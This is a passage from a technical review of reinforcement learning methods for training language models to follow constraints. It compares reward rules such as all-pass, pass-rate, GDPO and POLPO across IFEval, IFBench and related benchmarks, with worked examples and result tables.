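| OLMo 2 | base | – | 70.4% | – | 46.6% |
| OLMo 2 | instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

After training, the base model in each pair scored slightly lower on IFEval and higher on IFBench than its instruction-trained counterpart. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better generalisation to reasoning. This is plausible, because a model that can draft and count before answering can work through a rule it has never practised. But the two groups also differ in their earlier training, so a fair test would have the instruction-trained models reason too. The base models also did poorly on other tasks. The trained Qwen base model scored 15.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics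 problems, because it had learned little besides following constraints.

After IF-RLVR, the instruct version of OLMo 2 scored 74.5% on IFEval, far below Tülu's 92.2%, but the two had the same score on IFBench. A model's score on familiar constraint types is evidently a poor guide to its score on new ones.

### Adding the constraint in a later turn

In a second version of both tests, the model sees a request, an answer, and an instruction to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues used this version to test whether training in one setting carries over to the other. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

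| Training data | IFEval, one turn | IFBench, one turn | IFEval, rewriting | IFBench, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 89.1% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Rewriting | 81.5% | 34.7% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| Both | 86.6% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 72.9% |

A model trained only on single-turn prompts was slightly better at rewriting text to satisfy new constraint types than a model trained on rewriting. Training on rewriting alone transferred poorly to single-turn prompts, bringing the single-turn IFBench score to 34.7%, only three points above the untrained model.

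The mixture did best on IFBench in both settings and added nine points to the single-turn score without any new constraint types. Varied settings may therefore help with new constraints as varied constraint types do, although a single run for each mixture is weak evidence.

### A replication by another group

In August 2026, Zhang, Yin and colleagues repeated the basic experiment as the baseline for a new method in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*. They are a different group from the one that developed HiR. They kept the 45,374 training prompts with three to five constraints and used GRPO with the summed reward. The scores below are the loose variants.

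| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.2% | 86.8% | 23.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.0% | 91.1% | 30.5% | 42.4% |

The second row is close to the result Pyatkin and colleagues reported for the same model, which rose from 74.7% to 89.1% on IFEval and from 31.3% to 45.9% on IFBench. This agreement makes it unlikely that the IFBench gain was a quirk of one training run. It doesn't rule out that near-duplicate constraint types contributed to the gain, because both groups used the same training constraints and the same test.

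Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual constraint types. Types that Qwen3-1.7B already handled well improved steadily, while results for the harder ones varied widely. Some types with very low starting accuracy hardly improved. The model had few successes to learn from on these types, and the summed reward counts an easy constraint as much as a hard one.

To address this, they added a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. For each constraint type in the training set that the model satisfied less than half the time, they collected up to 100 of the model's own successful answers, 900 in total. When all samples for a prompt failed, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to focus on that constraint first.

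This raised the IFBench score after reinforcement learning from 41.1% to 43.1% for the smaller model and from 42.4% to 48.4% for the larger one. The extra practice covered only constraint types used in training, so learning the hard ones appears to have helped with new types, at least for the larger model. Giving larger rewards for rarely satisfied constraints and combinations brought the scores to 50.1% and 52.6%.

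### Whether models overfit IFEval

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" on IFEval, meaning they have learned its 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general. Their main evidence is the gap between scores on IFEval and IFBench. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 89.0% on IFEval and 31.9% on IFBench. Others have adopted this reading. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, describe IFBench as a response to overfitting.

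A gap of this kind can also arise from harder constraints, and Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging ones for IFBench. Alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables throughout a paragraph is much harder than writing more than 400 words. Some tasks also depend on knowledge, such as listing the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude in order of latitude, which a model can fail through poor geography. Even a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably do much worse on IFBench.

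The experiments that bear on this question keep the test fixed and change only the training. The clearest evidence comes from adding IFEval's constraint types to IFTrain. The difficulty of IFEval stayed the same, so the higher scores must come from practice with its own types. The effect on IFBench was much weaker, which indicates that the benefit was largely specific to those types. The experiment with separate value ranges supports the same conclusion, but it also made some training constraints easier. Leaving out categories provides weaker evidence, because the model was already strong in the categories that could be left out of training without hurting its performance.

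These experiments support a limited version of the claim. Part of a high IFEval score can come from familiarity with its constraint types, but the same training also raised IFBench scores by 12 to 28 points across the instruction-trained models in both studies, so models also learn something general. None of the experiments involved GPT-4.1 or Claude, and their scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of the gap is due to difficulty. Training a model on half of the IFBench types and testing it on both halves could help answer this. If it reached 90% on the half it was trained on and stayed near 45% on the other, unfamiliarity would explain most of the gap. If it scored low on both halves, the gap would be due to the difficulty of the constraints.

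### Small changes to familiar constraints

A model might also have learned IFEval's particular prompts. In Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, the test for this is a benchmark called IFEval++, which keeps the 25 types and changes the prompts. (This group is distinct from the one behind AutoIF.) Each of the 541 IFEval prompts has nine variants, three of each kind:

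- **Rephrasing** keeps the request and constraints but words them differently.
- **Distractor addition** adds another constraint, which the score ignores.
- **Reconfiguration** changes a value or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

One language model wrote the variants, and another that could see the scoring code checked them. In a trial, this check caught 898 of 900 prompts with deliberate errors.

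The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model gets all ten versions right. Across 46 models, it was well below ordinary IFEval accuracy. For each kind of change, the table also gives the share of cases in which a model gets two versions right.

| Model | IFEval | Two, rephrased | Two, distractor | Two, reconfigured | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 78.4% |
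| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 46.6% | 22.2% |

Dong and colleagues describe the results in the last column as a large loss of reliability, with relative drops of 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. But getting all ten prompts right is harder than getting one right even if the changes have no effect, just as meeting ten constraints at once is harder than meeting one. If GPT-5 had an accuracy of 95.9% on every version and its failures were independent, it would get all ten right in 66% of cases, less than the 78.4% it achieved.

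The columns for two versions are more informative about memorisation. GPT-5 got both versions right in 93.0% of cases, so it must have got each one right at least that often. A single change therefore lowered its score by at most three points, and memorised prompts can explain very little of its IFEval score. The corresponding limit is about four points for Llama and 12 for Qwen3-0.6B, so memorisation could explain more of Qwen's score. IFEval++ can't detect overfitting to the constraint types, because it uses the same 25 types as IFEval.

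Rephrasing lowered scores the least when models had to get four versions right. GPT-5 did so in 90.4% of cases with rephrasing, 88.7% with reconfiguration and 86.5% with distractors. The effect of distractors fits the earlier finding that extra constraints make the existing ones harder to meet. Reconfiguration can also make a constraint stricter, since "around 450 words" rules out many answers that "at least 400 words" allows.

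In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with a length constraint and changed only that constraint. They asked for at least, at most or around a given number of words, using every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. Qwen3-8B met some limits but failed others close by, and it was least consistent with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made it fail many prompts. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the extra failures can't be due to difficulty. The model writes a different answer for each wording, and some of those answers are too long.

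## Mathematical analysis of rewarding partial success

Checking an answer against k constraints produces k pass-or-fail results. GRPO and most other reinforcement learning methods need a single number, so developers have to choose a rule for combining the results into one reward. All the common rules give the highest reward to answers that meet every constraint, but they differ in how they score answers that fail at least one. When k is large, nearly all of a model's answers early in training fail at least one.

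### Four rules for combining the checks

Let cⱼ be 1 if an answer meets constraint j and 0 otherwise. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, define three common rewards:

all-pass reward = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₖ

pass-rate reward = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k

weighted sum = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Averaged over many prompts, the all-pass reward equals all-constraints accuracy. The pass-rate reward equals per-constraint accuracy if all prompts have the same number of constraints. The reward in IF-RLVR is a weighted sum. With equal weights, it is k times the pass rate, where k is the number of constraints. GRPO produces the same updates for both rewards because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor k. VerIF averages two all-pass rewards, one for the hard constraints and one for the soft ones.

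Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, changed the order of the calculation instead. GRPO adds up the results for the constraints and then normalises the total within the group. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises first:

1. For each constraint, it subtracts the group's mean result from each answer's result and divides by the group's standard deviation.
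2. It adds up each answer's normalised results, with weights if the developer wants them.
3. It rescales these sums across the whole training batch, again by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

The last step stops the updates from growing with the number of constraints. It doesn't change which answers rank above others, so the example below leaves it out.

### One group of four answers

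Suppose the sky prompt has only its three hard constraints, and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | At most 40 words | Includes "scattering" | Exactly three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The usual name for an answer's normalised score is its *advantage*. The three main rules give these advantages:

| Answer | All-pass | Pass-rate | Separate normalisation |
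|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| B | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

**All-pass.** No answer meets all three constraints, so every reward is 0 and the group provides no signal.

With the **pass-rate** reward, A, B, C and D score 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3, with a mean of 7/12 (about 0.583). A, B and D are 0.083 above the mean and C is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is √((3 · 0.083² + 0.25²)/4), or about 0.144. Dividing the differences from the mean by the standard deviation gives 0.58 for A, B and D and −1.73 for C. B is reinforced no more than A and D, although it is the only answer with three sentences.

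**Separate normalisation.** All four answers meet the word limit, so this constraint adds 0 to each. Only A and D include "scattering", which gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and D get +1 and B and C get −1. Only B has three sentences, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so B gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The sums are 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 for A and D, −1 + 1.73 = 0.73 for B, and −1 − 0.58 = −1.58 for C.

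These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of answers, as does *C-MORAL* (2026), which applies GDPO to designing molecules. *C-MORAL* also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all answers get the same result. Liu and colleagues' examples divide by one less than the number of answers, which would shrink every advantage by 13% in a group of four without changing how the answers compare.

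B scores higher because separate normalisation works like a weighted sum in which each constraint's weight is 1 divided by its standard deviation in the group. Here the weights are 2 for "scattering" and 2.31 for the sentence count. If a share p of the answers meets a constraint, its weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when half the answers meet the constraint and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. In a group of 16, a constraint that either one or 15 answers meet has about twice the weight of one that eight meet. GDPO therefore rewards the only answer that meets a rare constraint as strongly as it penalises the only answer that breaks a constraint all the others meet.

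A developer could also give the sentence count a larger fixed weight. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the rewards are 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the GRPO advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. However, Liu and colleagues found that weights often don't have the intended effect when one objective is much easier than another, because the model keeps concentrating on the easy one. They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the more difficult one. If the word limit and "scattering" count only when an answer has three sentences, B earns 2 and the others earn 0, so B's advantage is 1.73 and the others' is −0.58. The all-pass reward goes further and makes every constraint conditional on all the others.

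Calculation with any of these rules is not enough to show whether B is better than A. A, B and D each meet every constraint that C meets plus one more, so C is clearly the worst. But A and B each meet a constraint that the other misses, and the checks don't measure which constraint matters more. The pass-rate reward scores A and B equally, while GDPO ranks B higher. Yamashita and colleagues use a training method that has no single reward and leaves such pairs unranked.

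### What GDPO distinguishes

The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information when it normalises the total reward. Suppose a prompt has two constraints and a group has two answers, one that meets neither constraint and a better one that meets at least one. Liu and colleagues calculate that GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better answer meets one constraint or both, so meeting both does not strengthen the update. GDPO assigns ±0.71 when the better answer meets one constraint and ±1.41 when it meets both.

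A simpler fix is to drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.5 and ±1 in the same two cases. But with larger groups or more constraints, this version distinguishes far fewer combinations of results than GDPO does.

Liu and colleagues also give an example in which two answers meet only the first of two constraints and a third answer meets only the second. GRPO gives every answer an advantage of 0 because their totals are equal. The paper states that GDPO's advantages would not be 0, which is true for each constraint separately but not for their sum. The first two answers get +0.71 for the first constraint and −0.71 for the second, while the third gets −1.41 and +1.41. With equal weights, each answer's values sum to 0. If the answers in a group only trade one constraint for another, GDPO provides no more signal than the pass-rate reward.

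### Why a model can settle on mediocre answers

As the four-answer example shows, partial credit always provides some signal when answers differ in how many constraints they meet, whereas the all-pass reward may not. But this signal can mislead. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can pull a model towards mediocre answers that are likely at the start of training and keep it there for an arbitrarily long time.

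The explanation rests on how strongly training pushes each answer. In the simplest case:

push on an answer = its probability × its advantage

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the model's current average reward. Training reinforces an answer that the model often writes and that has a moderate advantage more strongly than an excellent answer that the model rarely writes.

One of Shang and colleagues' simulations has five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The average reward at the start is 0, so each answer's advantage equals its reward:

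| Answer | Probability at the start | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |

The push on the mediocre answer is eight times as strong as the push on the best one. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, some of the mediocre answer's gain comes from the best answer, whose probability falls at first even though the push on it is positive. As the mediocre answer becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best answer's advantage shrinks to about 0.2. Since the best answer is also rarer than before, the push on it becomes tiny and training almost stops.

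When Shang and colleagues changed the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the model moved directly towards the best answer. They repeated the simulation with the best answer starting at 10% and 15%. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the longer the mediocre answer delayed the model.

With one easy and one difficult constraint, a mediocre answer meets only the easy one. If the goal is to meet both, the pass-rate reward for this answer is too high. The all-pass reward gives it zero, so training with that reward can't reinforce it.

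### Assumptions behind the theorem

The proof relies on several simplifications:

- **A linear softmax policy.** Each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and the model gives the answer a score that is a weighted sum of them. The exponentials of the scores, scaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities. In a real language model, the features themselves change during training.
- **Exact gradients.** Every possible answer influences each update in proportion to its probability. GRPO sees only the answers it happens to sample.
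- **One prompt.** The model can't learn a constraint from an easier prompt and apply it to this one.
- **Very small steps.** The analysis treats training as a continuous process.

The main theorem also assumes that the answers share no features, so making one answer more likely affects the others only because the probabilities must sum to 1. Let p be the starting probability of the best answer. If the mediocre answer receives a mediocre reward, the time needed to get close to the best reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13). If it receives the lowest reward, the time is at most proportional to p^(−1). The gap between these times grows without limit as p approaches 0.

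The delay is finite for any given p, so the model isn't stuck forever. The two exponents are also close together, so p has to shrink by a factor of ten trillion for the guaranteed ratio between the two times to grow tenfold. However, these are only bounds, and the actual delay can be longer.

The theorem covers a narrow range of starting points. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, its conditions require the model to give the mediocre answer at least 95% of the time and the best one less than about eight times in a million. Training on sampled answers would then almost never include a full success, so the all-pass reward would hardly work either. Using exact gradients favours the all-pass reward by removing this difficulty. The simulations add important evidence because they show the delay at less extreme starting points and with sampled answers.

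Shang and colleagues also worked out what happens when answers do share features. If the features of the best and the mediocre answer point in opposing directions, the delay is longer, and the model may never reach the best answer. If they point in similar directions, reinforcing the mediocre answer makes the best one more likely too. When the two are extremely similar, the model may reach the best answer only with the partial reward. For instance, learning to write 45-word answers probably helps a model learn to meet a 40-word limit, but learning to start with a verb probably does little to help it write words that run through the alphabet in order.

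### Training on pairs of constraints

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and added the same two IFBench constraints to each. In one version of the training, an answer earned 0.5 for each constraint it met, while in the other it earned 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Each of the 1,000 training steps used 16 prompts with 96 answers per prompt, compared with 16 answers per prompt in the IF-RLVR experiments.

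One pair combined an easy constraint, that the answer start with a verb, with a difficult one, that each word start with the next letter of the alphabet. The model learned only the easier constraint with partial credit, but it could learn both with the all-pass reward. The other pair required exactly 13 numbers and every word on its own line. The model initially met these two constraints at similar rates, and it learned both under either reward.

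Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs. One of the unequal pairs required at least five pronouns and required each sentence to be exactly five words longer than the one before.

In the Qwen experiment with the unequal pair, however, the all-pass reward taught both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, whereas partial credit at least taught one. The outcome of the all-pass runs varied even with a fixed random seed, because small differences in GPU computation were enough to change it. When full successes are rare, much depends on whether the model happens to produce enough of them early on.

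Unequal starting rates did not always cause a problem, either. In two other pairs, Qwen initially met one constraint far more often than the other, but it learned both quickly with partial credit. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required starting with a verb and counting from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. With the all-pass reward, Qwen learned both constraints in one of these pairs and neither in the other.

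A simple model helps to explain these exceptions. Suppose a model meets an easy constraint with probability a and a difficult one with probability b, independently, and a separate parameter (the log-odds) controls each. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average rewards and the pushes on the difficult constraint's parameter are:

| Reward | Average reward | Push on the difficult constraint |
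|---|---|---|
| Pass-rate | (a + b)/2 | b(1 − b)/2 |
| All-pass | ab | ab(1 − b) |

Both pushes are positive, so partial credit would slow the model's learning but not leave it stuck. The all-pass reward pushes harder on the difficult constraint than partial credit does when a is above one half, and more weakly when a is below it. A model can get stuck only if learning the easy constraint makes it less likely to meet the difficult one, as in the theorem, where raising one answer's probability lowers that of others. The starting rates alone are not enough to tell whether a given pair of constraints behaves this way.

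The experiment also can't show how common the problem is. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those with representative behaviour, without saying how many pairs showed each pattern. They measured success on the training prompts, and every prompt in a run had the same two constraints. But in IF-RLVR training, a difficult constraint appears alone in some prompts and alongside different constraints in others, so the model can practise it in ways the paired experiment doesn't allow.

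### Partial credit first, all-pass later

The all-pass reward reinforces nothing until an answer meets every constraint, but it then separates full successes sharply from the other answers. Suppose answer B in the four-answer example later also includes "scattering" and so meets all three constraints. The all-pass reward then gives B an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. The pass-rate reward gives B 1.41, C −1.41, and A and D 0, so it no longer discourages answers with the wrong number of sentences that meet the other two constraints.

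This suggests starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-pass reward. Shang and colleagues cite *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that this can work. The task in that paper was to write programs for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. For one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct found no full solution in 128 attempts per puzzle.

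Training with only the all-pass reward made no progress, and training with only the share of tests passed as the reward stalled after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct. But when Sun and colleagues switched from that stage to the all-pass reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%. The first stage had raised the success rate just enough for some programs to earn the all-pass reward, which gave the model successes to learn from.

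The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a single full solution. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed CRPL, also found no clear benefit on more ordinary programming problems. They used partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps and the all-pass reward for the rest. Their model solved 40.6% of the test problems with one attempt, the same as a model trained with the all-pass reward throughout. With 16 attempts, the figures were 57.8% and 57.6%. The model could already solve many of the problems before this training, so partial credit was less necessary at the start.

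Li, Liu and colleagues also examined groups in which no program passed every test. Their analysis suggests that the updates from partly correct programs often point in different directions and cancel out. A crude program can pass many tests through a shortcut that doesn't lead to a correct solution, while a nearly correct one can fail many because of a small mistake. This objection applies less directly to constraints. The tests for a program all sample the same underlying requirement, but each constraint is a separate requirement, so meeting one more helps the user. The updates can still conflict if two constraints are hard for the model to meet together.

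Before training, a developer can estimate how often the model satisfies every constraint by sampling several answers to each prompt. In a typical training set, this rate will be high for prompts with one constraint and close to zero for prompts with many, so no single switching point suits them all. Shang and colleagues propose studying rewards that adapt to the prompt and the stage of training, but have not tested one.

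## Experiments comparing ways to combine per-constraint rewards

Instead of a single reward, Yamashita and colleagues use Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which learns only from pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Other recent methods keep a single reward but change what earns it. Nearly all the comparisons use small models and hard constraints.

### Leaving some answers unranked

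Suppose a model writes three answers to the sky prompt with its three hard constraints:

| Answer | At most 40 words | Includes "scattering" | Exactly three sentences | Pass-rate advantage | POLPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 |

One answer *Pareto-dominates* another if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. E dominates G because both keep to the word limit but only E includes "scattering". F is the only answer with the required three sentences, but it fails the other two constraints, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any other answer. The pass-rate reward still discourages F as strongly as G, whereas POLPO neither encourages nor discourages F.

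The method turns these comparisons into a training objective in three steps:

1. Each answer gets the score β · log(π/π₀), as in DPO. The score is 0 at the start and rises as training makes the answer more probable.
2. The scores give every complete ranking a probability. An answer takes first place with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The remaining answers compete for second place in the same way, and so on.
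3. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that fit the known comparisons, and training raises the total:

loss = −log Σ P(ranking), summed over the rankings that fit

Three of the six rankings of E, F and G put E above G. At the start all six are equally likely, so the combined probability of those three is one half. F can rank anywhere, so its score cancels out and the loss is the same as the DPO loss for E and G. With several comparisons, the loss differs from a sum of DPO losses because the comparisons must all hold in the same ranking.

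In the instruction-following experiments, this calculation added at most 0.12% to the time of a training update. A group provides no signal if no answer dominates another, but at most 1.3% of the groups that Yamashita and colleagues examined had answers with different results and none that dominated another.

### A controlled test with three-branch programs

Yamashita and colleagues first tested POLPO on FizzBuzz, a simple programming exercise. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. The learner fills in three branches, choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words for each. Each number from 1 to 60 is a separate check. The learner is a small set of probabilities, not a language model, so the researchers could calculate its exact chance of writing a correct program.

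The experiment used three pairs of divisors, with five random seeds for each pair. POLPO reached a 90% chance of a correct program in all 15 runs, after about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. The all-pass reward did not reach 90% in any run within the limit of 512,000 programs. The pass-rate reward reached it in three of five runs for 3 and 5, three of five for 3 and 7, and one of five for 3 and 11.

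The last pair shows how partial credit can stall. The only number up to 60 that is a multiple of both 3 and 11 is 33. After 153,600 programs, the learner with the pass-rate reward passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. With POLPO, the chance was 99.28%.

Two variants show that POLPO's loss is not enough by itself. One used the same loss but compared only fully correct programs with the rest, and also never reached 90% on these tasks. The other ranked programs by the number of checks they passed. It needed more programs than POLPO for the first two pairs and failed in two of five runs for the third.

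### Results by number of constraints

For the experiments on constraints, Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the IF-RLVR data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. They set aside 2,000 prompts for testing and dropped 17 that were too long. The split is random, so the test prompts have the same constraint types as the training prompts. The table shows all-constraints accuracy by the number of constraints, K, averaged over three training runs. "DPO on dominance pairs" applies the ordinary DPO loss to every pair in which one answer dominates the other.

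| Training | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 29.9% | 18.5% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 27.1% |
| GRPO, all-pass | 90.7% | 65.9% | 45.8% | 28.6% | 19.8% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 90.1% | 66.0% | 48.7% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 57.1% |
| GDPO | 89.1% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 56.8% |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 92.4% | 69.3% | 53.4% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 61.0% |
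| POLPO | 92.1% | 69.7% | 54.9% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 61.3% |

The all-pass and pass-rate rewards gave almost the same results, even with five constraints, where they differed by 0.7 points, or one of the 135 test prompts. This is surprising, because the starting model met all five constraints on only 3.7% of those prompts. Before training, the all-pass reward provided a signal in 17.7% of groups and the pass-rate reward in 47.7%. But about half of the training prompts have only one or two constraints. The model often succeeded on these, so it could learn many constraint types from them under either reward.

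POLPO's lead of 5.7 points over the pass-rate reward at K = 5 is a difference of about eight prompts, and POLPO's scores at K = 5 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. The overall lead of 4.2 points is more reliable, because POLPO's overall score varied by 0.2 points between runs and the pass-rate reward's by 1.7.

It is less clear that the lead comes from leaving some pairs unranked. In 38.8% of the starting groups, dominance put the answers in the same order as the pass rate. Only about 9% of groups contained different results that dominance could not order, and this share fell below 3% by the end of training. The two methods therefore mostly worked from the same rankings. They also used different losses, and the GRPO runs with the two simple rewards had an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO on dominance pairs came within 0.3 points of POLPO, which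 suggests a DPO-style loss may account for much of the gain.

Training with POLPO's loss on pass-rate rankings could settle this, but Yamashita and colleagues did so only for programming. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 42.0% when trained this way and 44.7% when trained with POLPO. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67.4% and 67.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

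The choice of method mattered even less on MulDimIF. The same starting model scored 57.3% before training, 88.3% after training with the all-pass reward, 89.1% with the pass-rate reward and 90.1% with POLPO.

### From one constraint to five

After POLPO training, the model met a single constraint 92.1% of the time. If constraints were independent and equally hard in every list, it would meet five at once about 66% of the time (0.921⁵ ≈ 0.66). The measured rate was 26.2%. The next table shows the same calculation for the starting model.

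| K | Starting model, predicted | Starting model, measured | POLPO, predicted | POLPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.5% | 29.9% | 84.8% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 17.7% | 18.5% | 78.1% | 54.9% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 7.4% | 72.0% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 3.7% | 66.3% | 26.2% |

The starting model's measured rate is close to the prediction, while the trained model's is far below it. The other training methods show the same pattern. With the pass-rate reward, for example, the predicted rate for five constraints is 59% and the measured rate is 20.5%. Training evidently improved performance on single constraints much more than on lists of constraints.

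One possible explanation is that some constraints are hard to satisfy together. Before training, the model failed many constraints even when they appeared alone, which could hide this difficulty. Once the model satisfies most constraints alone, difficult combinations make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

However, the types of constraint may also differ with K. The starting model fell only slightly below its prediction, so the longer lists probably don't contain many more types that were hard from the start. But they could contain more types that training does little to improve, which would produce the same pattern. The results therefore don't show how much of the shortfall comes from combining constraints. A direct test would pair each of a prompt's five constraints, on its own, with the same request. If the trained model met each one about 92% of the time, the shortfall would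 come from combining them. If it met each one about 77% of the time, their individual difficulty would be enough to explain the shortfall, because 0.77⁵ is about 27%.

### Correct answers and obeyed constraints

The pass-rate and all-pass rewards differ much more on MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with one to three hard constraints each. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on other problems with nearly the same constraint types and counted a correct solution as one more check. A wrong solution that meets all three of a problem's constraints therefore passes three of four checks, so it scores 0.75 under the pass-rate reward and 0 under the all-pass reward.

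They trained and tested the model with and without reasoning ("thinking") before its answer. The table shows the share of problems on which it met all constraints, the share it solved, and the share on which it did both.

| Training | No thinking: constraints | Correct | Both | Thinking: constraints | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 25.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
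| GRPO, all-pass | 55.7% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 41.9% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, pass-rate | 76.0% | 27.1% | 19.3% | 70.5% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| POLPO | 81.4% | 26.9% | 21.4% | 78.1% | 40.2% | 33.8% |

When the model answered without thinking, the pass-rate reward led it to meet all constraints on 20 percentage points more problems than the all-pass reward did, but to solve four points fewer. The pass-rate reward encourages this trade because it rewards better formatting even on problems the model cannot solve, while the all-pass reward can teach formatting only on problems the model sometimes solves. The model produced a correct solution in the right form on about as many problems with either reward, 85 with the all-pass reward and 81 with the pass-rate reward.

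With thinking, the pass-rate reward led on both measures, perhaps partly because it taught the model to finish its reasoning. A response whose reasoning never ends counts as failing every check. With the all-pass reward, responses that missed at least one constraint met only about 8% of their constraints on average, compared with 42% in the runs without thinking, which suggests many of them never reached a final answer. The pass-rate reward gives an unfinished attempt 0 and a finished but wrong one more than 0, so the model learns to finish even on problems it can't solve.

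POLPO had the highest share of fully successful answers both with thinking on and with it off, but with thinking off it led the all-pass reward by only five problems. These results come from single training runs, so only the large differences are informative.

### When all the answers are equally good

*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi et al., 2026) keeps the pass-rate reward but changes how GRPO turns it into advantages. The main problem it addresses is the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight answers meet four of five constraints and the eighth meets three. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, and would get the same if it met none, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. The advantages would also be the same if seven answers met one constraint and the eighth met none, even though that group is much worse. If all eight meet the same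 number, every advantage is zero.

The method has three main parts. The model writes its answers at different temperatures, the setting that controls randomness, so that the answers in a group differ more often. It also compares each answer with a fixed standard as well as with the group. For an answer with pass rate r to a prompt with C constraints, the fixed comparison is:

anchor = 2√C · (r − 0.5)

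With four constraints, the anchor is +2 for meeting all of them, 0 for meeting two and −2 for meeting none. The third part of the method passes both the anchor and the usual group comparison through a curve that caps gains at 1.25 and losses at −2, so failures count more than successes. This idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The final advantage then weights the anchor at 20% and the group comparison at 80%.

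The anchor restores a signal when all answers get the same reward, but that signal can reinforce a mistake the answers share. For example, if every answer meets three of four constraints, the anchor is +1 for all of them. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also tried a version that avoids this by replacing 0.5 with the group's mean whenever the mean is higher.

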